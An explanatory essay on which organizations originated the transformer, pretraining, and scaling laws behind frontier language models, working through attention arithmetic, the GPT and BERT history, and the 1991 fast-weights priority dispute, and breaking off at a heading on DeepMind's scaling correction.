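# Which organizations originated the key innovations behind frontier language models

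## What goes into a frontier language model, and what does it mean to originate a part of it?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. A frontier language model is one of the most capable general-purpose language models at a given date. Companies that build these models depend heavily on methods that others published first. Six stand out: the transformer, scaling laws, mixture-of-experts, reinforcement learning from human feedback, chain-of-thought prompting, and reinforcement learning for reasoning. They came from different organizations, and several have more than one plausible originator.

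The makers of the strongest models publish little about how they build them, but developers of slightly weaker models publish much more. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a model of the same name, is a useful running example because the model uses all six methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describe much the same sequence of stages. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, estimates that its reasoning performance is roughly three to six months behind the frontier. *K2-Horizon*, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, documents six models, including their data and code.

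### The network

A neural network is a series of layers that each do simple arithmetic. A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time so that the network's final output comes closer to what the developer wants.

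A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary (about 200,000 tokens in Microsoft's case). Gundersen's *A History of Large Language Models* illustrates training with a Virginia Woolf sentence that begins "Intellectual freedom depends". The network receives "Intellectual", and training slightly adjusts the parameters to make "freedom" a more probable continuation. It then receives "Intellectual freedom", with "depends" as the continuation, and so on through the text. To write, the trained model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

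Two of the six innovations concern the design of the network. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, consists of layers in which each token draws on other tokens through a mechanism called attention. Microsoft's model is a transformer with 78 layers. Mixture-of-experts replaces some of the large blocks inside those layers with many smaller sub-networks, called "experts", and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Microsoft's router sends each token to 8 of 512 experts, so the model has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 35 billion per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the largest model with publicly downloadable parameters as of July 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion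 per token, with 16 of 896 experts active.

The number of parameters in use matters because it sets the cost of training. Developers measure that cost as training compute, the total count of floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP, as Our World in Data defines it, is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, gives a rule of thumb for transformers that read their training data once:

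training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running a token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count. With 35 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the main training run of Microsoft's model. Epoch AI puts the original 2017 transformer, with its 213 million parameters, at about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly a million times less. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or some 10,000-fold in all.

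### Pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the network learns to predict text. Microsoft used 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books, papers and news, followed by 3.55 trillion in what developers now call mid-training, with data weighted towards the skills the finished model needs. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and accounts for most of its cost. As *K2-Horizon* explains, developers therefore use small experiments to settle the main decisions beforehand, so that they don't spend months of computer time on a poor design.

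Scaling laws enter at this point. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. Microsoft trains a "ladder" of progressively larger models and fits the curve

L = A × C^(−α) + E

where L is the prediction error, C is the training compute, and E is the error that no amount of compute would remove. A sets the size of the part that compute can reduce, and α sets how quickly it falls. The curve lets the developer put a price on a new idea. Suppose a modified design reaches a certain error with some amount of compute, and the curve indicates that the old design would have needed 30% more to get there. Microsoft AI then records an efficiency gain of 1.3. It repeats the comparison at several sizes, because the benefit of a new idea often shrinks as models grow.

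### Post-training and reasoning

A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. *How language models are trained* (2026), a teaching page from the University of New Mexico, shows this by giving the same message to two versions of a small model. The message is from someone who is overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The version with only pretraining continues the text, because nothing in its training marked the message as one side of a conversation. Post-training teaches the model to answer. Part of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token prediction, but on examples of good answers.

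The rest is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts instead of imitating a correct text supplied by the developer. Something scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Two of the six innovations differ mainly in what does the scoring.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes indirectly from people. Annotators compare answers to the same request, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raschka's *Understanding Large Language Models* describes this sequence in InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT. Microsoft still trains a reward model on human preferences, but now combines its scores with scores from other AI models and with automatic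 checks, such as whether an answer kept to a length limit.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning scores a model's answers by checking them, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or running software against its tests. Microsoft AI's procedure builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method from DeepSeek. The model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If one of four attempts is right, training makes the tokens in that attempt more likely and those in the other three less likely. Microsoft AI discards problems where nearly all the attempts are right or nearly all are wrong, because they leave little to compare.

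Chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, is harder to place in the sequence because it began as a way of prompting and has since moved into training. A user could get better answers by asking for the steps, or showing an example of them, without changing the model's parameters. The written steps are a large part of what reinforcement learning for reasoning improves, and Microsoft raised the permitted length of an attempt from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens as training went on.

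The order and importance of these stages keep changing. RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* describes a single pipeline of fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning in 2022 and 2023, then a shift to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2025. For 2026, it describes a trend toward training separate specialists and then combining them. All three of the 2026 reports describe this approach. Microsoft trains three specialists and fine-tunes a single model on their outputs, DeepSeek also trains one model to imitate its specialists, and the Abu Dhabi team merges the parameters of five specialists directly.

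The six methods leave out much of what goes into a frontier model. Microsoft AI measured an efficiency gain of 1.69 between the second and fifth versions of its base model, from changes that included finer-grained experts and a better way of sharing work among them. Such gains add up, but the changes behind them are rarely the subject of a famous paper.

### Four meanings of "originate"

Microsoft trained its model from scratch, without copying the outputs of other companies' models, but it used methods from other companies. The transformer and the model's pattern of attention layers came from Google, its token vocabulary from OpenAI, the compressed form of its expert layers from NVIDIA, and the starting point for its reinforcement learning method from DeepSeek. This list is not necessarily a record of who invented each method, because "originated" can mean at least four things: having the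 idea, making it work, making it work at large scale, and getting others to adopt it.

Who gets credit for penicillin depends on which step is counted. Alexander Fleming had the idea in 1928, when he noticed that a mould in his London laboratory was killing bacteria, but he did not turn it into a usable drug. *History of penicillin* credits that step to a team at Oxford under Howard Florey, who from 1939 worked out how to grow the mould and how to extract and purify the active substance, then tested it on animals and patients. The American Chemical Society, in *Pfizer's work on penicillin for World War II becomes a National Historic Chemical Landmark* (2008), credits Pfizer's deep-tank fermentation with making mass production possible, although other groups worked on deep fermentation too. Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley also had to persuade companies to adopt the drug. British factories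 were busy with other wartime drugs, so the two travelled to the United States in July 1941 and, according to the National WWII Museum (2017), convinced Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle to help. The 1945 Nobel Prize recognised the people behind the idea and the first working drug, Fleming, Florey and Ernst Chain, another of the Oxford team, but not those who made enough of it to matter in the war.

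The neural language model could likewise be dated to any of several points. The idea that a neural network can generalize by spreading what it learns across many units goes back to the 1980s. According to Gundersen, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal were the first to apply it to predicting the next word, in 2003. Training was so slow that in 2010 most practitioners still preferred models that counted short sequences of words. Researchers learned to train neural networks on large datasets only around 2012.

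The definition of "originate" partly determines which organizations a tally credits, even when the tally doesn't state its definition. Crediting whoever had the idea tends to favour universities and older work, while crediting whoever made it work at large scale favours organizations that could pay for the computers.

All four meanings are also hard to apply because outsiders can usually date a method only by its publication or release. In practice, the originator is whoever published or released it first, and a company that used it earlier in private gets no credit. The public record is probably least complete for training data. Microsoft AI withholds its full list of datasets and suppliers, partly for competitive reasons, and *K2-Horizon* describes the pipelines that produce training data as the part of model development that even open releases disclose least often. Histories built on published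 papers will therefore give too much weight to network designs and training methods, and too little to data.

### The organizations

Google has had two of the main research groups. Google Brain started inside the company in 2011. DeepMind was an independent London company until Google bought it in 2014. The two groups ran separate research programs under the same parent company until April 2023, when they merged as Google DeepMind.

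OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2021. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has run an AI research laboratory since 2013 and released its Llama models for others to download. Microsoft was best known in this field for years as OpenAI's main investor, and now trains its own models. NVIDIA designs most of the chips developers use to train models, and also publishes research and models. Baidu, the Chinese search company, ran a laboratory in Silicon Valley in the 2010s. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou in 2023 and publishes both its models' parameters and long reports on how it made them. Universities such as Montreal, Toronto, Stanford and Berkeley have far less compute than the large companies but supplied many of the early ideas and many of the people.

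Epoch AI names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta as the best-resourced frontier developers. Baidu, DeepSeek and the universities are not on that list, although each has a claim to part of at least one of the six innovations. Some proposals would put frontier AI research under a single state-directed program. What such a program would lose depends on whether the ideas have come only from a few well-funded laboratories, which it would absorb anyway, or also from places its planners would have had no reason to include.

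## Who created the transformer and the practice of pretraining it on text?

Eight researchers at Google published the transformer in June 2017 as a system for translating between languages. A year later, OpenAI published the first transformer pretrained on general text and then adapted to other tasks. Both groups built largely on earlier work. Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, came from a university laboratory in Montreal, and Google had already tried pretraining with an older kind of network in 2015.

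### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. At first the vector depends only on the token and its position in the text. Attention then adds information from other tokens. In "Mary saw herself", for example, the vector for "herself" is more useful once it contains information about Mary.

For every token, the network calculates three further vectors by multiplying the token's vector by three tables of parameters, which it learns in training. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful to this token. The key represents the kind of information a token can supply, and the value is the information itself. To update "herself", the network takes four steps:

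1. It multiplies the query for "herself" by each token's key, number by number, and adds up the results. This sum is the dot product, and a high one means a good match.
2. It divides each dot product by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors.
3. It turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total.
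4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds them up.

Here is the calculation with invented numbers. The query for "herself" is (1, 1, 1, 1), so d is 4 and √d is 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √d | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| saw | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 10) |
| herself | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (4, 4) |

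The result is 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 10) + 0.245 × (4, 4), or about (7.6, 1.9). Most of it comes from "Mary". Training adjusts the parameters until queries match the keys that help with prediction, without anyone programming in the grammar of pronouns.

The network does this for all tokens together. If the rows of a table Q hold all the queries, and K and V hold the keys and values in the same way, the four steps become

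Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where QKᵀ is the table of every query's dot product with every key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, explain that for random vectors the variance of the dot product equals d. With long vectors, one token would often get nearly all the weight, and small adjustments to the parameters would then make almost no difference, which slows learning.

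A transformer layer runs several of these calculations side by side, each with its own parameters, so that one "head" can link pronouns to names while another tracks something else. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer. With only one, its translation score was 0.9 points lower. After attention, each token's vector passes separately through a small ordinary neural network, which mixture-of-experts models later divided up. Attention alone would treat "Mary saw John" and "John saw Mary" as the same three tokens, so Vaswani and colleagues marked word order by adding a distinct pattern of numbers to the vector at each position.

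### Why transformers train faster than recurrent networks

The best translation systems before 2017 were mostly recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, a vector that it updates after each token. The summary after token 100 depends on the summary after token 99, so the network can't process the two at once. Training chips can do thousands of multiplications simultaneously, and a recurrent network leaves much of that capacity idle. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) identifies this sequential reading as the bottleneck that the transformer removed.

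A transformer keeps no running summary, and the whole text is available during training, so the network can compare all the tokens in one large multiplication. It only has to stop tokens from drawing on later ones, which would reveal the word it is supposed to predict. Vaswani and colleagues did this by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. In the example, "saw" can draw on "Mary" and on itself but not on "herself". A text of a thousand tokens therefore gives the network about a thousand predictions to learn from in a single pass.

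Distance between tokens also matters less with attention, which connects them directly. In a recurrent network, information from the first token reaches the thousandth only if it is preserved through 999 updates of the summary.

Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. "Attention Is All You Need" puts the work of an attention layer on the order of n²d operations for n tokens, where d is here the length of a token's vector, and that of a recurrent layer at nd². For a 50-token sentence and vectors of 512 numbers, that is about 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for recurrence. With vectors of that size, attention needs more operations than recurrence once the text is longer than 512 tokens, although it can still do them in parallel. The parallelism helps only when the text already exists, because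 a transformer generates new text one token at a time.

### The 2017 paper

"Attention Is All You Need" lists Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser at Google Brain, and Niki Parmar, Jakob Uszkoreit and Llion Jones at Google Research. Aidan Gomez gave the University of Toronto as his affiliation and Illia Polosukhin gave none, but both did the work while at Google. The paper states that all eight contributed equally and that their names are in random order.

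"Attention Is All You Need" records who did what. Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, meaning attention among the tokens of a single text. Vaswani and Polosukhin built the first transformer models. Shazeer proposed the division of attention scores by √d, the multiple attention heads and the method of marking token positions. Parmar and Jones tested many variants, and Kaiser and Gomez wrote much of the software that made the experiments fast.

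They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a system's word sequences match human translations. Their larger model scored 28.4 from English to German. The previous best, a combination of several models from Facebook, had scored 26.4. From English to French, the larger model's score is 41.8 in the abstract and the results table but 41.0 in the text of the results section. The best earlier single model had scored 40.6.

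Training the larger model took three and a half days on one machine with eight NVIDIA P100 chips. A smaller version took 12 hours and still beat every earlier system at English-to-German translation, with a BLEU score of 27.3. It used less than a twentieth of the compute the team estimated for Facebook's combination of models. A university could have afforded either run, so Google's advantage in 2017 was probably not its computing power, though it did have a group of people free to try many variants quickly.

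Vaswani and colleagues also tried the design on English parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammatical structure. With little tuning, it came close to the best specialised systems, an early sign that the transformer was useful for more than translation.

### What Google took from elsewhere

The attention mechanism in the title of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) was already three years old. Earlier neural translation systems compressed the whole source sentence into one vector and generated the translation from it. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio suspected that this single vector was a bottleneck. They had the system weigh the parts of the source sentence again for each word it produced. Cho and Bengio were at the University of Montreal. Bahdanau, an intern in Bengio's laboratory,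 gave Jacobs University Bremen as his affiliation.

In Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?*, Bahdanau recalls that his group hurried to publish because researchers at Google were ahead with a large recurrent model that ran on eight chips. His own system ran on one. He got the idea for attention partly from school translation exercises, in which his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. Bengio supplied the name late in the drafting.

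Bahdanau's network was still recurrent, with attention added to it. Over the next few years, according to *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers mostly modified attention or applied it to new tasks, and some moved towards the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues cite earlier uses of self-attention from the University of Edinburgh, Salesforce, and a collaboration between Montreal and IBM. They also cite a 2016 Google paper, co-written by Uszkoreit, that used attention without a recurrent network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their new step was to build a whole translation system using attention without a recurrent network. Bahdanau says he hadn't foreseen that attention could be the core operation of a network, and that when he read the 2017 paper he told his colleagues recurrent networks were dead.

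Two other parts made it possible to stack many layers. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so each layer has to learn only a correction, and information can pass through a deep network without being lost. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia popularised them in December 2015 in ResNet, a network for recognising images. Layer normalization rescales the numbers in each vector to a standard range, which makes training more stable. Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton published it from Toronto in 2016. The 2017 transformer applied it after each block of a layer. Many later models apply it before each block. Raschka notes in *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper* that a later study found this works better. The transformer team also used a method from Edinburgh for cutting text into pieces of words, and current language models use versions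 of it.

Google therefore has the best claim to the transformer as a complete design, while most of its components came from universities and from Microsoft.

### Was there a transformer in 1991?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked on neural networks at the Technical University of Munich in the early 1990s, says that he published the first variant of the transformer in March 1991. He makes this claim in *Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2019), an essay he has since updated several times. In the preface to *Munich 1991* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2026), David Ha, who used to work at Google Brain, writes that Schmidhuber's laboratory published nearly every core component of today's language models within a few months in 1991.

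The 1991 system consists of two networks. The slow one changes its parameters only in training. For each input it produces two vectors, which correspond to a key k and a value v, and uses them to change the parameters of the fast one. The change is the table of every number in v multiplied by every number in k, written vkᵀ. The fast network adds these tables together as inputs arrive, and multiplying the total by a query q gives

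(v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ) q = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + v₃(k₃·q)

The right-hand side is a sum of values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with the query, which is attention without the softmax or the division by √d. In the "Mary saw herself" example, the weights would be 4, 0 and 2, and the result would be (48, 8). With the left-hand side, the network stores one table of fixed size and doesn't compare every token with every other, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

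Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber proved this equivalence in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021). Their proof applies to "linearised" attention, a simplification that other researchers had proposed to save compute, but not to the 2017 transformer. That transformer uses softmax, which can't be rearranged in the same way because each weight depends on all the scores at once. The 1991 network also applied its fast parameters directly to the input, whereas a transformer first turns the input into a query.

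Softmax measurably improves a transformer's predictions. A linear transformer, which does without it, stores keys and values in a table of fixed size, which can hold only so many pairs before they interfere with one another. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* reports a language-modelling test in which a standard transformer reached a perplexity of 34.1 and a linear one 38.3. Lower is better, since a perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones.

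Turing Post replies to Schmidhuber that his 1992 paper on the method doesn't use the word "attention", that he didn't make the method work, and that there is no evidence his work influenced Bahdanau. The first objection is weak because a method can exist before its name, and Schmidhuber's 1993 follow-up does describe learning "internal spotlights of attention". The other two are stronger. Bahdanau says the idea arose independently in Bengio's laboratory. He also thinks it was inevitable once chips were fast enough, which, if true, means less depended on any one group.

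Whether the fast-weight work influenced Google is harder to settle. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Toronto and Google, already presented fast weights as a way to implement attention. The transformer paper's 40 references include two that Schmidhuber co-wrote, both about recurrent networks, and none about fast weights. The omission is at most a missing citation, since the authors may have arrived at the design independently.

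In *Five Months in Munich*, the blogger akmaier credits Schmidhuber with the mathematics of linear attention and the 2017 team with a combination of parts that worked on real text and suited modern chips. This seems right, and it gives Munich a good claim to one of the ideas and Google the claim to making the transformer work. akmaier makes a similar point about residual connections. Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter proposed the principle in a 1991 thesis, and Schmidhuber's group published a related design for very deep networks in May 2015, about seven months before Microsoft published its own.

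The older line of work has also become more relevant to current models. Schlag and colleagues proposed a better rule for updating the fast parameters, one that corrects an old entry instead of only adding to it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in 2025, uses a descendant of that rule in three of every four layers because it reduces the computing resources needed to process long texts.

### Pretraining before the transformer

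The 2017 transformer was trained on pairs of sentences that human translators had to produce, about 4.5 million of them for English and German. A model that learns to predict the next word can use ordinary text without such preparation, because the text already contains the right answer. Gundersen points out that in this respect the neural language model Bengio's group published in 2003 is conceptually the same as today's frontier models.

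Pretraining adds the idea that a network trained to predict text learns things that help with other tasks. Schmidhuber claims a version of this for 1991 as well. He stacked recurrent networks so that each predicted its next input and passed on only what it failed to predict, which made the whole stack easier to train on a task afterwards. This preparatory training was self-supervised in the modern sense, but its purpose was to make deep networks trainable at all, and he didn't use it to extract general knowledge from large amounts of text. For language, Gundersen points to work from 2008 and 2010. In 2008, Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston showed that a neural language model could serve several other tasks. A 2010 paper by Joseph Turian and colleagues improved existing systems by giving them word vectors that a neural network had learned.

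In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), Andrew Dai and Quoc Le of Google reused a whole trained network rather than just its word vectors, which capture only a small part of what it has learned. They trained a recurrent network either to predict the next word or to read a passage and reproduce it, then used its parameters as the starting point for tasks such as deciding whether a film review was positive. The pretrained networks were more accurate and easier to train than networks that started from random parameters. Google published this basic procedure of pretraining and fine-tuning two years before the transformer.

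In early 2018, two groups outside the large companies showed how much pretraining on text could do. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a small group known for free machine learning courses, and Sebastian Ruder, a doctoral student in Ireland, called their version ULMFiT. They pretrained a recurrent network on about 100 million words of Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it in stages so it wouldn't lose what it had learned. ULMFiT cut errors by 18 to 24% on most of the six classification tasks they tested. On one task, with 100 labelled examples, it matched a network trained from scratch on 10,000.

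ELMo came from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, and the University of Washington. Matthew Peters and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict text in both directions and passed the resulting vectors to other systems. A word such as "bank" had a different vector in each sentence, and using these vectors improved on the previous best results in all six tasks they tested. Ha and Schmidhuber describe ELMo and ULMFiT as the first large language models and note that both used long short-term memory, a kind of recurrent network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber developed in the 1990s.

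### GPT and BERT

In April 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that a single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, even though no one had labelled the reviews by sentiment. In June 2018, Radford, Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Ilya Sutskever replaced the recurrent network with a transformer in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. The resulting model was the first GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer".

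The model had 117 million parameters and was trained on about 7,000 unpublished books. Fine-tuned separately for each task, it set new records on 9 of 12 benchmarks. In the paper's tests, removing pretraining lowered the average score by 14.8 points, from 74.7 to 59.9, while replacing the transformer with a recurrent network lowered it by 5.6 points. Both therefore contributed, and pretraining seems to have contributed more.

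Little in GPT's design was OpenAI's own. Google had already published the transformer, the version of it that GPT used, and the pretraining procedure before OpenAI combined them. OpenAI's team credited Dai and Le's work and ULMFiT as the closest earlier work. A translation transformer has two halves, one that reads the source and one that writes the translation, and GPT used only the writing half. OpenAI took that arrangement from a January 2018 Google paper on generating Wikipedia articles, which Shazeer and Kaiser co-wrote.

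Google released its own pretrained transformer, BERT, in October 2018. Jacob Devlin and colleagues built it from the half of the transformer that reads the input. They hid 15% of the tokens in a text and trained the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. This suits tasks in which the whole text is available, such as classifying a sentence or finding the answer to a question in a document. One version, made about the same size as GPT for comparison, averaged 79.6 on a standard set of language tasks, against GPT's 75.1. A larger version, with 340 million parameters, averaged 82.1. BERT had also learned from more text than GPT, so the method may not account for the whole difference. Within a year Google was using BERT in its search engine.

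Filling in blanks looked like the better choice on the evidence available in late 2018, but OpenAI continued with next-token prediction and made its model larger.

| Model | Date | Developer | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | OpenAI | 117 million | about 7,000 books |
| BERT | October 2018 | Google | 340 million | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | 40 gigabytes of web pages |
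| T5 | October 2019 | Google | 11 billion | about 750 gigabytes of web pages |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web |

As the table shows, Google's BERT was larger than GPT, and its T5 was seven times as large as GPT-2. Google and OpenAI differed more in what they expected a larger model to do. Google pretrained BERT and T5 so that developers could fine-tune them for particular tasks. With GPT-2, Radford and colleagues proposed that a good enough text predictor would do many tasks without fine-tuning, because the web contains examples of people translating, summarising and answering questions. To get a translation from GPT-2, they gave it a few pairs of English and French sentences and let it continue the pattern.

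GPT-2 translated poorly, scoring 11.5 BLEU from French to English, far below systems built for translation. Results like this were little evidence that the approach could compete with fine-tuning, and OpenAI next tried it with far more computation. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters. By the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per training token, training its 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, some 40,000 times Epoch AI's figure for the original transformer. Given examples in the same way, GPT-3 scored 39.2 on the same translation test. It had been trained on much more French than GPT-2, so size doesn't explain all of the improvement. The same model could also answer questions, do simple arithmetic and write news articles that people struggled to tell from real ones, all without any change to its parameters.

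OpenAI contributed to pretraining by being the first to make it work with a transformer, and by choosing to keep enlarging a simple text predictor while a rival method was scoring higher. Google had the people, the transformer design and more computers, so it could have made the same choice.

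## Who found that language models improve predictably with scale?

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, OpenAI published formulas for how a language model's error falls as its size, training data and compute grow. The measurements behind these formulas supported OpenAI's choice to keep enlarging its text predictor. Bell Labs had made similar predictions for small neural networks in 1993, and Baidu had shown in 2017 that they also work for language models. DeepMind found in 2022 that OpenAI's formulas led developers to make models too large and train them on too little text.

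### What a power law tells a developer

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. Suppose a model's prediction error L depends on the amount of training data D as

L = B × D^(−β)

where B and β are constants. Doubling D then multiplies L by 2^(−β), whether the developer starts with a million tokens or a billion. If β is 0.5, four times the data halves the error. If β is 0.0656, the figure Baidu measured for language models that predict whole words, doubling the data lowers the error by only about 4%. Halving it would take nearly 40,000 times as much data.

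On a graph with logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line with slope −β. A developer can extend the line from a few small models, as Microsoft does with its ladder, to decide whether a run that costs a hundred times more is worth the money. If the formula includes model size as well as data, the developer can also use it to divide a budget between them. Most formulas add a constant, like the E in Microsoft's curve, because all text is partly unpredictable.

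### From Bell Labs to Baidu

In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories used power laws to choose between neural networks that read handwritten digits. Training a new design on all 60,000 examples would take three weeks. Comparing designs on a small sample was quicker but risky, because their ranking can reverse between 10,000 and 20,000 examples.

Cortes and colleagues assumed that a network's error on new examples falls towards some limit a, as a + b/n^α for n training examples, while its error on the training examples rises towards the same limit, as a − b/n^α. Adding the two errors gives 2a, and subtracting them gives 2b/n^α, which is a straight line when plotted against n on logarithmic scales. A few runs on small training sets are enough to estimate both the limit and the slope. From runs on up to 12,000 digits, they predicted that with all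 60,000 the new network would make less than half as many errors as the old one. The result of the full run agreed well with the prediction.

Bell Labs varied only the amount of data, on small problems. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory used about 50 years of processor time to study the same question in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they trained models on subsets of the data, each roughly twice the size of the last, and searched for the model size that worked best with each subset. They trained their word-level language models on 0.1% to 40% of a dataset of about a billion words.

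Error followed a power law in all four tasks. Theory had suggested that the exponent, β, should be 0.5 or 1, but the measured values were between about 0.07 and 0.35, and language models had the lowest. The best model size also grew predictably with the amount of data. For word-level models, it grew in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power of 0.69, so with ten times the data, the best model had about five times the parameters.

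Hestness and colleagues also concluded that a better network design lowers the whole line without making it steeper. If so, developers could safely test designs on small datasets. But for language, the team had compared only different kinds of recurrent network, and more recent evidence suggests that the transformer is an exception. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers and recurrent networks of up to about 30 million parameters. The recurrent networks needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach one level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so a small test would have greatly understated the transformer's advantage.

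Baidu had to search for the right model at each data size. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, a team based mainly at MIT, proposed a single formula for both quantities:

error = a/n^α + b/m^β + c

Here n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters and c is the error that remains with unlimited amounts of both. Adding parameters reduces only the second term, so a model with too little data soon stops improving however large it gets. They tested the formula on six image datasets and three text datasets. For text, they varied model size by a factor of about 4,000 and data by a factor of 32. When they fitted the formula to models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, it predicted the full-size results with an average error below 5%. Their largest text model had only 41 million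 parameters, but DeepMind later fitted essentially the same formula to models hundreds of times larger.

### OpenAI's rule for spending compute

Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and Sam McCandlish of OpenAI led the work that made language models' predictable improvement with scale famous. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), they and their colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that doubling the number of parameters lowers the error by about 5% when there is plenty of data. The network's shape mattered little, since changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the error by only a few percent.

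Kaplan and colleagues called Baidu's work perhaps the closest to theirs, and noted that Rosenfeld's paper had appeared after they finished. Their main addition was to treat compute as a fixed budget, so that a larger model has to train on less text. They estimated that the best number of parameters grows as the 0.73 power of compute and the best number of tokens as the 0.27 power, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data".

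*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the budget rule looks odd beside Kaplan's other results, in which error falls slightly faster with more data than with more parameters. The rule came from a separate fit of error against model size and the number of training steps. In that fit, extra steps soon stopped helping, so it seemed best to build a very large model and stop training it early.

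Kaplan and colleagues noticed that this rule led to a contradiction. If data grew that slowly, then at around a trillion parameters and 10²⁴ FLOP, their formula for compute would predict a lower error than their formula for data allowed. They stressed that these figures were very uncertain, and suggested that transformers might have extracted all the reliable information in text by that point. In hindsight, the contradiction more likely arose because the rule prescribed too little data.

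### DeepMind's correction

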